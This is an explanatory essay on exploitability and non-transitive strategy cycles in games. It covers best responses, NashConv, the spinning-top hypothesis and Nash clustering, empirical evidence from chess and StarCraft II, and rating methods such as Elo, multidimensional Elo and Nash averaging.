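# Strategy Cycles and the Exploitability of Learned Policies

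## Games, best responses and the meaning of exploitability

Game theory studies situations in which each participant's result depends on the others' choices as well as its own. A game in this sense has players, actions open to each of them, and a payoff for each player at every possible ending. Chess, poker, auctions and duels between aircraft are all examples. A policy, often called a strategy, gives an action, or a probability for each action, for every situation a player can observe. Engineers often obtain policies by machine learning, letting a program play millions of games and adjusting it towards whatever wins.

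A learned policy normally comes with a record of victories, but a policy that has beaten every opponent so far may still lose heavily to the next one. This can happen because many games contain non-transitive cycles, in which policy A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. A policy's exploitability is the amount it loses, relative to what perfect play would secure, against the opponent that plays best against it. The question is whether anyone can show that a learned policy, including one that controls a weapon, has low exploitability. A list of beaten opponents is poor evidence for a weapon's policy, because an enemy has strong reasons to look for its counter. Better evidence has to start from exact definitions, and rock-paper-scissors is enough to state almost all of them.

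### Mixing, hidden moves and the value of a game

In rock-paper-scissors, let a win pay 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. The two players' payoffs always sum to zero, so the game is zero-sum. The three moves form a cycle, so no single move is safe. *The Rock-Paper-Scissors Game* (Zhou, 2016) explains that a player who always throws rock loses to paper, and that a player who throws only rock and scissors can never beat an opponent who always throws rock. An alert opponent can exploit any regularity, so the only safe policy is to throw all three moves with equal probability, independently in each round. A policy that randomises like this is called mixed, and one that never randomises is called pure.

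Randomising helps because neither player sees the other's choice before making their own. Rock-paper-scissors can be written as a game with turns, in which the first player seals a move in an envelope and the second player then chooses. The second player is in one of three states, one for each possible sealed move, and cannot tell which. Game theorists call these indistinguishable states an information set, and a policy must use the same move probabilities in every state of the set. *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games* (Johanson, Waugh and colleagues) gives the example of poker, where all deals that differ only in the opponent's cards fall into one set.

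Hidden information can make randomising necessary for optimal play. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (Schmid, 2021) contrasts games such as chess, where both sides see everything and some optimal policy never randomises, with rock-paper-scissors, where every pure policy has a worst-case payoff of −1 and the uniform policy has a worst-case payoff of 0.

A player that had to publish its policy before the opponent chose one would pick the policy with the best worst case. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that publishing first is no disadvantage in a two-player zero-sum game if both sides may randomise, because the highest average score that one player can guarantee equals the lowest average score to which the other can hold it. This score is called the value of the game, and it is 0 for rock-paper-scissors.

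A Nash equilibrium is defined differently, as a set of policies, one per player, from which no player can gain by changing only its own. Schmid shows that in two-player zero-sum games both definitions give the same policies, which is why researchers care so much about equilibria there. A player who follows its half of an equilibrium gets, on average, at least the value of the game against any opponent. The value may favour one seat, as with white and black in chess, but a player who takes each seat equally often and plays an equilibrium policy in both cannot lose on average.

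A model can compute an equilibrium without playing it. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) tested six current language models on matching pennies, a two-move game in which one player wants the moves to match and the other wants them to differ. Foster read a sample of the models' step-by-step reasoning. In all 16 replies from Gemma 4 and all 12 from Qwen3.8, the model worked out the equilibrium mixture but then justified a single action. A policy is what the player does, so these models had nearly pure policies even though they had worked out the mixture. Even when Foster gave the models a random-number tool, an informed opponent could earn roughly 4 to 14 per cent more than its equilibrium payoff against four of the six, partly because some models often did not use the tool.

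### One policy, measured

A best response to a policy is the policy that scores highest against it while it stays fixed. Write v for the value of the game, p for the policy under study, b(p) for a best response to it, and u(p, b(p)) for what p earns on average against that response. Johanson and colleagues then define:

exploitability of p = v − u(p, b(p))

A policy is unexploitable when this difference is zero. The table shows what an opponent earns with each move against a policy that plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each.

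| Opponent plays | against rock (50%) | against paper (25%) | against scissors (25%) | average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.25 |
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 | −0.25 |

The best response to the biased policy is to always play paper. The biased policy earns −0.25 against it, and the value of the game is 0, so the exploitability is 0.25 per game. Mixed opponents need no separate check, because a mixed opponent's score is a weighted average of the three scores in the last column and cannot exceed the largest.

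If a policy plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities R, P and S, an opponent earns on average S − P with rock, R − S with paper and P − R with scissors. These three numbers add up to zero, so unless all of them are zero, at least one is positive and the opponent can exploit the policy by playing that move. All three are zero only when R, P and S are equal, so uniform play is the only unexploitable policy in the game.

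Trained systems can be far more exploitable than the biased example. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, had versions of Meta's Llama-3.1 language model play 500 matches of ten rounds against a program that could read the model's move probabilities before each round. The 70-billion-parameter version trained to follow instructions won 17.0 per cent of rounds and lost 67.1 per cent, a net loss of about 0.50 per round. The same model before that training had a net loss of 0.15 per round.

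### Why some figures are twice as large as others

The definition above measures a single policy, but many papers measure a pair of policies, one for each player. They add up how much each player could gain by switching to a best response and call the sum NashConv. If both players use the biased policy, each could gain 0.25 by switching to paper, so NashConv is 0.5. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) divides NashConv by the number of players and calls the result exploitability, which is again 0.25 in this example.

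Summing over both seats removes the need to know the game's value v, which may be unknown in a large game. In a zero-sum game, one seat's value is the negative of the other's, so the two cancel and only the best responders' winnings remain. Halving the sum gives the average over both seats, which is what a poker player would lose per hand to a best responder, since players swap seats from hand to hand.

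Papers do not all use "exploitability" for the same quantity. *Last-Iterate Convergence with Full and Noisy Feedback in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2022), for example, uses it for the sum without halving it. In Leduc poker, a research game with a six-card deck, Timbers and colleagues give a NashConv of 4.74 for a player that picks its actions uniformly at random, while *BluffJAX* (2026) gives an exploitability of 2.3736. The two figures agree after accounting for the factor of two, but a reader who missed it would conclude that one random player was twice as exploitable as the other.

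Halving NashConv also hides differences between the two players' policies. If one player uses the biased policy and the other uses the uniform one, NashConv is 0.25 and half of it is 0.125, which is neither player's exploitability.

### The worst opponent tried and the worst opponent possible

Suppose that a tester wants to measure the exploitability of the biased policy but considers only rock and scissors. Rock breaks even on average against this policy and scissors loses, so no mixture of the two does better than break even, and the tester reports an exploitability of 0. The true figure is 0.25, because the best response is paper, which the tester left out.

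Each opponent found gives a lower bound on the policy's exploitability, because the policy loses at least that much to someone. An upper bound is a proved limit on what any opponent in a stated class can gain, and matches against particular opponents cannot establish one, however many are played. The table above establishes one because it covers every move in the game. The tester's result is also an upper bound if it is stated as applying only to opponents who never play paper.

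In practice, testing mostly produces lower bounds on exploitability, which can fall well short of the true value. Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023), in *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, had 43 programs play matches of 1,000 rounds. Most of the programs were entries or test opponents from two programming competitions. On average, a program lost 316 points to whichever of the 43 beat it by the most. When the researchers trained learning algorithms against each program separately, the average loss rose to 420. Even 420 is only a lower bound, because a better learner might have won by more.

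The program in West and Potts's experiment always countered the model's most likely next move, which maximises the chance of winning the round but not always the average payoff. Against a policy that plays rock 40 per cent of the time, scissors 35 and paper 25, the counter to the most likely move is paper, which earns 0.05 per round on average. Rock earns 0.10, because it beats scissors and ties with rock. The losses that West and Potts measured are therefore lower bounds on what an opponent could win, and one who planned over all ten rounds might have won still more.

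Sampling error can make a policy look more exploitable than it is. Lanctot and colleagues found that uniform play, whose true exploitability is zero, appeared to lose 9.31 points per match to its worst opponent. They attributed this partly to taking the largest of 43 results, which favors results inflated by luck. Foster avoided the problem by using half of each model's recorded choices to choose the best counter and the other half to score it. Without some such precaution, an estimate measured from play may exceed the true exploitability and so fail as a lower bound.

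In a single round of rock-paper-scissors, a policy's exploitability can be found by checking it against each of the three moves. This becomes difficult in larger games. *Population-based Evaluation* counts about 3.5 billion situations for a player of repeated rock-paper-scissors who remembers only the last ten rounds. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) computes exact exploitability for its mid-sized test games, which a computer can search completely, and uses head-to-head matches for the large ones.

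### What a low figure leaves out

An unexploitable policy need not be good at winning. In rock-paper-scissors, uniform play against an opponent who always throws rock wins, loses and ties equally often, so it averages zero. Always throwing paper would win every round against this opponent but lose every round to scissors. A player who throws paper with probability q and plays uniformly the rest of the time earns an average of q per round from the rock player and has an exploitability of q, because an opponent who always throws scissors earns the same amount from that player.

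That rate holds for policies that ignore what has happened so far. A policy with memory can start cautiously and change its play once the opponent's habits become clear. Among the 43 programs, the competition winner Greenberg earned an average of 288 points per match, while uniform play earned 0. Greenberg's worst average result against any of the others was a loss of under 4 points. Exploitability and winnings can also diverge in poker, where one of the more exploitable entrants in the 2010 computer poker competition won the event that rewarded total winnings.

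Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026), in *AlphaExploitem*, trained a poker program against a varied pool of flawed opponents to teach it to depart from equilibrium play and profit from their mistakes. They report that it did so without losing ground against equilibrium opponents. This is reassuring about average results but is weak evidence about the worst case. In rock-paper-scissors, every policy scores exactly 0 against the equilibrium of uniform play, even one that always throws rock. Equilibrium players in poker do profit from some errors, but they win less than a best response would. In Leduc poker, Timbers and colleagues found that a near-equilibrium player won 0.72 per game from a learned policy whose exploitability was 2.39 per game (half its NashConv of 4.78).

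Rock-paper-scissors has only one equilibrium policy, but many games have several. *Which Nash Equilibrium?* (2026) finds that these policies all earn the same against a perfect opponent but different amounts against one who makes mistakes.

Exploitability is a coarse measure in games that end only in a win or a loss. Timbers and colleagues compare a strong chess player who loses to one clever line of play with a player who always resigns. Both lose every game to their best response, so both have the maximum exploitability. The measure also assumes that the opponent knows the policy fully. Johanson and colleagues doubted that an opponent without this knowledge would win the amounts they computed for poker programs. How reassuring this is depends on how long the policy stays unchanged and how many opponents can study it. Foster points out that experience against one copy of a language model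 could help an opponent beat the other copies.

### More players, or payoffs that do not cancel

The guarantees described so far depend on two players having exactly opposed interests. Changing the payoffs of rock-paper-scissors can give the players a reason to cooperate. In Zhou's version, the winner gets an amount a, the loser gets 0, and a tie gives each player 1. With a set to 2, this is the ordinary game with one point added to every payoff. With a set to 5, uniform play guarantees each player an average of 2 points per round whatever the other does, but two players who coordinate to avoid ties, with each equally likely to win, average 2.5.

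Equilibrium policies also lose this protection in other games. Schmid uses the example of Chicken, in which two drivers approach a crossroads and each either stops or goes. A driver who stops gets 0, a driver who goes while the other stops gains 1, and if both go they crash and lose 100 each. The game has three equilibria. In two of them one driver goes and the other stops, and if each driver follows the equilibrium in which it goes, they crash. In the third, each driver goes with probability 1/101 and earns 0 on average. Suppose one driver keeps to this last equilibrium and the other decides always to go. The reckless driver still averages 0, so it loses nothing by switching. The careful driver now averages about −0.99, even though its policy is part of an equilibrium.

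Adding players has the same effect, even if all the payoffs sum to zero. *Successful Nash Equilibrium Agent for a 3-Player Imperfect-Information Game* (2018) explains that a two-player game like Chicken can be turned into a three-player zero-sum game by adding a bystander who takes no action and absorbs the surplus or the loss. Third players who do act can also form alliances. In Guts poker, a simple game in which each player decides whether to stay in or drop out, *Game-theoretic analysis of Guts Poker* (2021) finds an equilibrium in which all players use the same policy, and proves that with three or more players no policy guarantees a non-negative return against others who coordinate.

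Researchers still use the word "exploitability" for multiplayer games. *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) does so, while noting that the term traditionally belongs to two-player zero-sum games. In multiplayer games, it measures how far a set of policies is from an equilibrium. Zero exploitability means that no player can gain by deviating alone, but it does not guarantee any player a minimum score whatever the others do.

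Schmid notes that in a game with many players, one can still in principle find a player's best guaranteed score by treating all the other players as a single opponent. The guarantee may be poor, as in Guts, but it is a true worst case. A policy that controls a weapon may operate among several adversaries, allies and civilians, so anyone who claims that its exploitability is low has to specify who counts as a player, what each is trying to achieve, and whether the figure allows for some of them acting together.

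## Evidence that real games contain strategy cycles

The rules of rock-paper-scissors create its cycle directly. Chess, Go and the war game StarCraft II have no such rules, and a practised player usually beats a beginner. If playing strength alone decided who wins, a policy that beat the strongest known opponents would rarely lose to the rest. Researchers have mostly tested whether strength alone decides by recording in a table which policies beat which, then looking for cycles.

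### The spinning-top hypothesis

In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) proposed that the games people play for enjoyment share a common shape. In their account, such a game must reward practice, so that players who improve start to beat less experienced ones. It must also allow several styles of about equal merit, such as chess openings that do well against some openings and badly against others. Clashes between styles produce cycles among players of similar strength, but large differences in strength still decide the result.

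"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" predicts few cycles at either extreme of strength. Skill matters more than style among the strongest players, and only a few policies are so bad that they lose to everything. A diagram with strength as height and the amount of cycling as width would look like a spinning top, narrow at both ends and wide in the middle.

In games where both players see everything, the tip has to be narrow, because some optimal policy never randomises, and a policy that nobody beats cannot belong to a cycle. This argument covers only perfect play, and even the strongest Go programs are imperfect. KataGo, one of the best, has lost to an attacking program that amateurs can beat. The argument also does not apply to poker or StarCraft II, where hidden information can make randomising necessary.

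### Nash clustering

Czarnecki and colleagues measured the width of the top with a procedure they call Nash clustering. It starts from an empirical game, which is a table of results from playing a finite set of policies against each other. The made-up table below has five policies, with 1 for a win by the row's policy and −1 for a loss.

| | Champion | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Novice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
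| Champion | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rock | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Paper | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Scissors | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Novice | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

The procedure first finds the equilibrium of the whole table, which is to play Champion every time because Champion beats every other policy. Champion alone therefore forms the top cluster. The procedure then deletes Champion and solves what remains. The equilibrium is now an equal mixture of Rock, Paper and Scissors, which breaks even against each of its own members and earns a third of a point per game against Novice. These three form the next cluster, and deleting them leaves Novice as the last. The cluster sizes are 1, 3 and 1, a small example of the spinning top shape. A large cluster means that a player at that level needs to mix many policies to be safe from the others still in the table.

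Czarnecki and colleagues prove that a higher cluster can at least break even against a lower one if it mixes its members well. An individual member can still lose to a strategy in a lower cluster, as Rock does to Novice.

Cluster size also misses some cycles. Novice beats Rock, Rock beats Scissors and Scissors beats Novice, yet Novice is the only policy in its cluster. Researchers therefore also count three-way cycles. They write a 1 wherever the row policy beats the column policy and a 0 elsewhere, then raise this matrix to the third power. Each diagonal entry of the result is the number of three-way cycles through that policy. The table above contains two such cycles. Counting longer cycles quickly becomes infeasible as tables grow, so studies generally stop at three.

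When a table has more than one equilibrium, the procedure uses the one that spreads its probability most evenly, so the same table always gives the same clusters. Czarnecki and colleagues concede that this choice can make the upper part of the spinning top look heavier than necessary.

### Why long games contain enormous cycles

The same paper proves that many games contain extremely long cycles by constructing them. Suppose each player can send the other n bits through its choice of moves while a win and a loss are both still possible. Then 2^n policies can be numbered and given any table of wins, losses and draws against one another, including one that forms a long cycle. Each policy encodes its own number in its opening moves and reads the opponent's number from the opponent's moves. It then looks up their result in the table and plays to bring it about, losing on purpose if necessary.

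The table can be anything, so it can have each policy beat every lower-numbered policy, except that the last policy loses to the first. The policies then form a single cycle of length 2^n.

For tic-tac-toe, Czarnecki and colleagues computed that each player can send 5.58 bits through its moves. Since 2^5.58 is a little under 48, any 47 by 47 table of results can be produced by some set of 47 tic-tac-toe policies. In Go, the players can divide the board into halves of 180 points and each fill their own half. The final position is always the same, but the order in which a player places 180 stones can carry more than 1,000 bits. Black then either resigns or plays on the empty centre point, depending on the prescribed result. Go therefore contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 policies. In a video game, sixty harmless movements per second for ten minutes would carry 36,000 bits.

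These policies are contrived and weak. A Go player that spends 180 stones spelling out a number leaves an ordinary opponent free to play as it likes. Czarnecki and colleagues place such policies in the thick middle of the spinning top. They matter for training because a learner that only tries to beat its previous opponent has an immense number of ways to do so without improving, but they are not evidence of cycles among competent players.

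In the published NeurIPS reviews of *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020), one referee objected that the paper's construction of long cycles would work in almost any game with a long sequence of moves, including one whose results came from a random table. If so, long cycles cannot be what makes a game interesting to people, and the case for the spinning-top shape has to rest on experiments.

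### Nine games

Czarnecki and colleagues looked for the shape in nine games. Eight were small board games: Hex on a 3 by 3 board, Go and Quoridor (a race in which players build walls) each on 3 by 3 and 4 by 4 boards, Connect Four, tic-tac-toe, and a version of tic-tac-toe in which completing a line loses. The ninth was StarCraft II. Even the small games have too many policies to list, since tic-tac-toe has about 10^567 deterministic policies that behave differently, so the researchers had to choose a sample.

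For the board games, the researchers wrote 2,000 agents. Some searched a fixed number of moves ahead, from none to nine, and chose at random when the search failed to reach the end of the game. Others used a tree search with 10, 100 or 1,000 simulated games per move. Each type came in 50 copies that differed only in their random choices. Every pair played twice, once in each seat. After they removed agents with identical results, about 1,000 remained per game on average. Each copy's random choices were fixed in advance, so replaying a match would give the same result and luck could not create false cycles.

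All nine games showed small clusters at the weakest and strongest levels of play and large ones in between. Games that theorists had invented for study looked different. In Blotto, each player divides ten units among five fields and tries to win more fields than the opponent. The clusters there kept growing towards the strongest play, because a player who favours particular fields can be exploited, so strong players must mix over every reordering of a good allocation. In the Disc game, each policy is a point on a disc and beats the policies that lie up to half a turn behind it, so the whole game is cyclic and its policies cannot be ranked by strength. Kuhn poker, a three-card version of poker used in research, resembled Blotto. This result fits the hypothesis less well, because people play poker for enjoyment, although not with three cards.

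A further experiment tested how many opponents a learner needs. The researchers started with a population of the weakest agents in a table and repeatedly replaced the oldest member with the weakest agent that beat the population on average, to imitate a learner that improves no more than it has to. Small populations cycled in every game. Above a critical size, the population reached the strongest agents in almost every experiment with the real games. No population size was enough in the Disc game, while a population of one was enough in a purely transitive game, where a single number for each player fixes the odds of every match.

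The five-policy table shows why population size matters. A learner that trains only against its latest version can go from Rock to Novice to Scissors and back to Rock without finding Champion. If the population contains Rock, Paper and Scissors together, Champion is the only policy that beats all three. Czarnecki and colleagues prove a general form of this for games whose policies fall into layers, with every member of a higher layer beating every member of a lower one. In these games, training keeps improving if each new policy beats the whole population and the population is at least as large as the widest layer still ahead. But finding the width of that layer requires searching the entire game, and anyone who could do that could solve the game. The experiment also involved no learning, since each "new" policy came from a finished table.

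### How the choice of agents shapes the result

Of the 2,000 agents, 900 were search programs with their goal reversed, so that they tried to lose. The researchers included them to make sure they found the lower half of the spinning top. Another NeurIPS referee doubted their value, because nobody designs such agents in practice, and suggested that random play would be a more natural floor. Without these agents, the figure might look more like a cone standing on a wide base.

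The bulge may also partly reflect the large number of sampled policies with middling skill. The paper's supplement describes an artificial game in which each policy's skill is drawn from a bell curve and the result between each pair gets its own random adjustment. Czarnecki and colleagues present it as a model of games of skill, and it also looks like a spinning top. These simple assumptions are enough to produce the shape because the random adjustments can reverse a result only when two skills are close, and a bell curve puts most policies close together in the middle. A referee had raised a similar concern, asking whether a table of random winners would give the same curve. The NeurIPS committee called the paper borderline and accepted it because its new perspective might start useful discussion.

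The StarCraft result has a separate weakness because its 900 agents all came from the training of one system, DeepMind's AlphaStar, which trained agents against a growing league of earlier ones. Czarnecki and colleagues write that they were observing the geometry of AlphaStar's training more than that of StarCraft II. No AlphaStar agent was trained to lose, yet the lower cone still appeared. They explain that later agents were trained to beat the early ones, which were never trained to defend themselves and so lost to nearly every other agent. Cycles became more common once the league added exploiters, agents trained only to beat particular opponents.

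### Human games of chess and Xiangqi

Researchers who use records of human games do not need to invent agents. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (Sanjaya et al., 2021) draws on more than one billion games from two free chess servers, Lichess and FICS. Most pairs of people never meet, so a table of individual players would be almost empty. The researchers therefore grouped players by rating and treated each group as a single policy. For every pair of groups, they averaged the results of games in which one group played white, did the same for games with the colours reversed, and combined the two averages into one entry. They built the table from a two-stage sample of the games instead of using all of them.

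They then applied Nash clustering and counted three-way cycles. Both measures showed a spinning-top shape, with the most cycling at ratings of roughly 1300 to 1700, the range of ordinary club and online players. They also reported that players improved their ratings more slowly where there was more cycling. This could be because players there kept meeting styles that countered their own. But many people stop improving at an average level for other reasons, which would produce the same pattern.

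*JiangJun* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) repeated the analysis on over 10,000 human games of Xiangqi, or Chinese chess. It again found a spinning top, with cycles most common among groups that won between 40 and 60 per cent of their games. Where two groups had no recorded games against each other, the missing result was filled in with the one their ratings predicted. These predicted results cannot form a cycle among themselves, because ratings put all groups on a single scale.

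Treating a group as one policy can hide cycles. If three players of similar rating beat each other in a circle, their games all fall within one group, so the table leaves them out. *Intransitivity in Theory and in the Real World* (Klimenko, 2015) shows that grouping can also create cycles between groups, even when the individuals are perfectly ordered. For example, nine players could have strengths 1 to 9, with the stronger always winning. If group A contains 2, 4 and 9, group B contains 1, 6 and 8, and group C contains 3, 5 and 7, then A beats B in five of the nine possible pairings, B beats C in five, and C beats A in five. Groups divided exactly by true strength could not overlap like this, but ratings only estimate strength. Lichess starts new accounts at 1500, in the middle of the range where the chess study found most cycles, so unless new accounts are filtered out, that range includes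 players whose strength is not yet known.

Ratings may be unreliable if cycles are real. Most chess ratings use the Elo system or a descendant of it, which gives each player one number and predicts results from the difference between two players' numbers. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan, 2024) proves that when results do not fit this model, the ratings players settle at depend on who plays whom. Three programs that Li and colleagues trained by self-play show how large the effect can be. Black beat Red in 62 per cent of games, Red beat Blue in 54 per cent, and Blue apparently beat Black in 63 per cent (the text has Red beating Black here, which contradicts the 62 per cent). Blue would settle about 92 Elo points above Black if Red and Blue never met, but about 113 points below Black if Blue and Black never met. Chess sites pair people of similar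 rating, so a player's rating group depends partly on which opponents the site chose.

### Cycles that luck creates

Chance can make results look cyclic even when the players' true strengths contain no cycle. If three players are exactly equal and each pair plays one decisive match, the eight possible outcomes are equally likely and two of them are cycles. So in a table of pure noise, a quarter of all trios will look like rock-paper-scissors on average. Small true differences also allow false cycles, though less often. A player rated 10 Elo points above another should win about 51.4 per cent of decisive games, and it takes nearly 5,000 games to tell this from an even match with reasonable confidence. A table that compares narrow rating groups can therefore need thousands of games per entry.

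In human data grouped by rating, chance alone tends to produce roughly the spinning-top shape that the hypothesis predicts. Chance can reverse the result only between groups with similar ratings. A group in the middle of the scale has such neighbours both above and below it, while a group at either end has them on only one side, so the middle groups end up in more false cycles.

In the supplement to *Real World Games*, Czarnecki and colleagues took a game without cycles, generated from ratings alone, and added random noise to its payoff table. The Nash clusters grew considerably.

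Li and colleagues' three programs played at least 100 games per pair. In 100 decisive games between evenly matched programs, Red would win 54 or more about one time in four, so its 54 per cent win rate is weak evidence that it beats Blue. If it does not, there is no cycle, and the programs rank Blue first, Black second and Red last. The results still do not fit a simple rating scale. If Blue beats Black 63 per cent of the time and Black beats Red 62 per cent, Elo's formula predicts that Blue should beat Red in about 73 per cent of games, but Blue won only 46 per cent.

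In *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022) gave each player two numbers, a strength and a consistency. The log-odds of one player beating another equal the difference between their strengths multiplied by both consistencies. A player with high consistency reliably beats weaker opponents and loses to stronger ones. If the best fit makes every consistency positive, the stronger player is always the favourite and the main pattern in the results has no cycles. They also proved that, apart from borderline cases, this kind of fit is either fully transitive or fully cyclic.

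The chess analysis used 4.7 million Lichess games between highly rated players, keeping only pairs who had met many times to reduce noise. Among pairs with more than 80 games, the fit was fully transitive. The StarCraft II analysis used 1.7 million tournament games, and the fit was less transitive than for chess even among pairs with more than 200 games. In a re-analysis of the tables from the 2020 study, small-board Go and AlphaStar were mostly transitive, while Blotto and Kuhn poker were cyclic.

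This is the most careful check on noise so far, but it does not overturn the chess result for ordinary players. The Lichess data covered only games between a player rated at least 2400 and one rated at least 2200, far above the 1300 to 1700 range, and the spinning-top hypothesis predicts few cycles among such strong players. Smaller cycles could also exist beneath a transitive main pattern, and a win rate near one half estimated from 80 games still has a standard error of about 5.6 percentage points. The StarCraft analysis ignored which of the game's three races each player had used, so a player who switched between races counted as a single policy.

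Evidence for cycles is stronger in games with simultaneous choices or hidden information. *Principal Trade-off Analysis* (2022) separates a table of results into its main trade-offs and finds clear cyclic structure in Pokémon, Blotto and Kuhn poker.

Whether a table shows cycles also depends on how different its policies are. Cebra and Strang (2024), in *The Almost Sure Evolution of Hierarchy Among Similar Competitors*, note that real competitive systems are mostly hierarchical, although hierarchies are a small part of what is mathematically possible. They show that as competitors become more alike, the expected pattern of results approaches a perfect hierarchy. Earlier work had found the same where small changes in a competitor produce only small changes in results. A developer who compares successive versions of one program may therefore see a hierarchy in a game that has many cycles. In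 Go, for example, two versions of AlphaGo once formed a cycle with Zen, a program from a different developer.

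## Rating policies that beat each other in cycles

*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) reports a cycle between the Go program Zen and two versions of DeepMind's AlphaGo. One version relied on a value network, which estimates who is winning, and the other on a policy network, which suggests moves. The value version beat the policy version in 70 per cent of games, the policy version beat Zen in all of them, and Zen beat the value version in 60 per cent. Any ranking of the three therefore puts at least one program above a program that usually beats it.

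### What Elo does with a cycle

The Elo system gives each player i a rating r_i and predicts that i beats j with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((r_j − r_i)/400))

In the Elo system, two players with equal ratings have even odds, and a player rated 100 points higher wins about 64 per cent of the time. After each game the winner gains K × (1 − the predicted chance of that win) points and the loser drops by the same amount, with K usually 16 or 32. An upset therefore changes the ratings more than an expected win does.

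Balduzzi and colleagues prove that Elo ratings settle when each player's total predicted wins equals its total actual wins. Only these totals matter, so very different tables of match results can produce the same ratings. In rock-paper-scissors, every move wins one pairing and loses the other, so all three get the same rating. Elo then predicts an even contest between paper and rock, although paper always wins.

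The Go programs do little better. The table gives the first-named program's win rate in each pairing, along with two sets of predictions that Balduzzi and colleagues fitted to Zen and seven versions of AlphaGo.

| Pairing | Measured | Elo | Multidimensional Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value version against policy version | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| Policy version against Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen against value version | 60% | 42% | 55% |

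Elo ranks the policy version first, the value version second and Zen last, which gives the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. The policy version ranks first because it beats Zen by a wide margin.

Elo's formula requires odds to multiply. If A is a 2 to 1 favourite against B, and B is a 3 to 1 favourite against C, then A has to be a 6 to 1 favourite against C. Every cycle breaks this rule, but so do some tables of win rates with a clear order. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which A beats B 55 per cent of the time, B beats C 52 per cent and A beats C 90 per cent. Multiplying the odds would give A only a 57 per cent chance against C. With ten copies of B among the players, the fitted ratings imply that A beats C about 63 per cent of the time, still far below the actual 90.

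### Separating the ranking from the cycle

The Hodge decomposition divides a table of results exactly into a part that a single rating per player can explain and a part that such ratings cannot. It comes from the study of flows, where it separates water running downhill from water going round in circles.

For the Go programs, each program's payoff in a pairing is its win rate minus 0.5, so an even contest scores 0. A program's rating is the average of its payoffs, including a 0 for the game against itself. The value version gets (0.2 − 0.1 + 0)/3, or 0.03, the policy version gets 0.10 and Zen gets −0.13. The difference between two programs' ratings is the transitive part of the payoff between them, and the rest is the cyclic part.

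| Pairing | Payoff | Transitive part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value version against policy version | 0.20 | −0.07 | 0.27 |
| Policy version against Zen | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| Zen against value version | 0.10 | −0.17 | 0.27 |

The cyclic part is the same in every row, so it is a pure game of rock-paper-scissors added to a ranking. It accounts for about 71 per cent of the table's sum of squares. The transitive part alone gets the same two pairings wrong as Elo.

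Balduzzi and colleagues use the logarithm of the odds as the payoff instead of the win rate. On that scale, Elo captures the transitive part, and the cyclic part vanishes exactly when some set of Elo ratings reproduces every win rate. The scale cannot handle the policy version's perfect record against Zen, because the odds of a certain win are infinite. The name "cyclic part" is also a little misleading, because results can have a cyclic part without containing a cycle, as in the example of A, B and C above. Bertrand and colleagues drew this distinction when they found that top-level chess results were transitive but did not fit Elo.

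Multidimensional Elo adds a correction for the cyclic part. In its simplest form each player has a rating r and two further numbers, a and b, and the predicted log-odds of i beating j are

r_i − r_j + a_i b_j − b_i a_j

Swapping the players reverses the sign of the whole expression, as it should. If a and b are the coordinates of a point on a plane, the correction works like the Disc game, so three players spaced evenly round a circle form a cycle. This version predicts the right favourite in all three Go pairings. Across all eight programs, the total error (the square root of the summed squared errors) fell from 0.85 to 0.35. Some improvement was to be expected, since each program now has three fitted numbers instead of one.

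Better predictions still do not settle which program to call best. Lanctot and colleagues also note that copies of a player can distort the new ratings, just as they can distort ordinary Elo ratings.

### Nash averaging, step by step

Balduzzi and colleagues proposed Nash averaging as a rating that copies cannot distort. The method treats the table of results as a game in its own right:

1. Write each result as a payoff, here the win rate minus 0.5.
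2. Imagine two people who each secretly name a program. The two programs play, and each person receives their program's payoff. Either person may choose at random.
3. Find the equilibrium of this game, which is a mixture of programs that no choice beats on average.
4. Rate every program by its average payoff against that mixture.

Let V, P and Z be the weights of the value version, the policy version and Zen in the mixture. Against this mixture, the value version earns 0.2P − 0.1Z on average, the policy version earns 0.5Z − 0.2V and Zen earns 0.1V − 0.5P. None of these can be positive, or the other person would name that program every time. They are all zero when Z = 2P and V = 5P. Since the weights add up to 1, P is 0.125, Z is 0.25 and V is 0.625.

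| Program | Average win rate | Worst payoff | Equilibrium weight | Nash rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value version | 55% | −0.1 | 0.625 | 0 |
| Policy version | 65% | −0.2 | 0.125 | 0 |
| Zen | 30% | −0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

Nash averaging rates all three programs 0, a tie. This is reasonable for a cycle, but it isn't much help to someone who has to pick one program. They could compare the worst payoffs instead. The policy version has the best average, but an opponent who expects it can play the value version and gain 0.2 per game. The value version loses at most 0.1, to Zen, and the mixture loses nothing to any of the three.

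The weights don't measure quality. Zen has twice the weight of the policy version, even though Zen loses to it every time. In a cycle of three, each program's weight is proportional to the margin between the other two. The value version has the largest weight because the policy version beats Zen so heavily that a mixture with too much Zen would be easy to exploit, and enough weight on the value version stops the policy version from profiting.

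The weights also depend on the scale. On a log-odds scale, with the perfect record capped at 99 per cent, they become roughly 0.79, 0.07 and 0.14, but the three-way tie remains.

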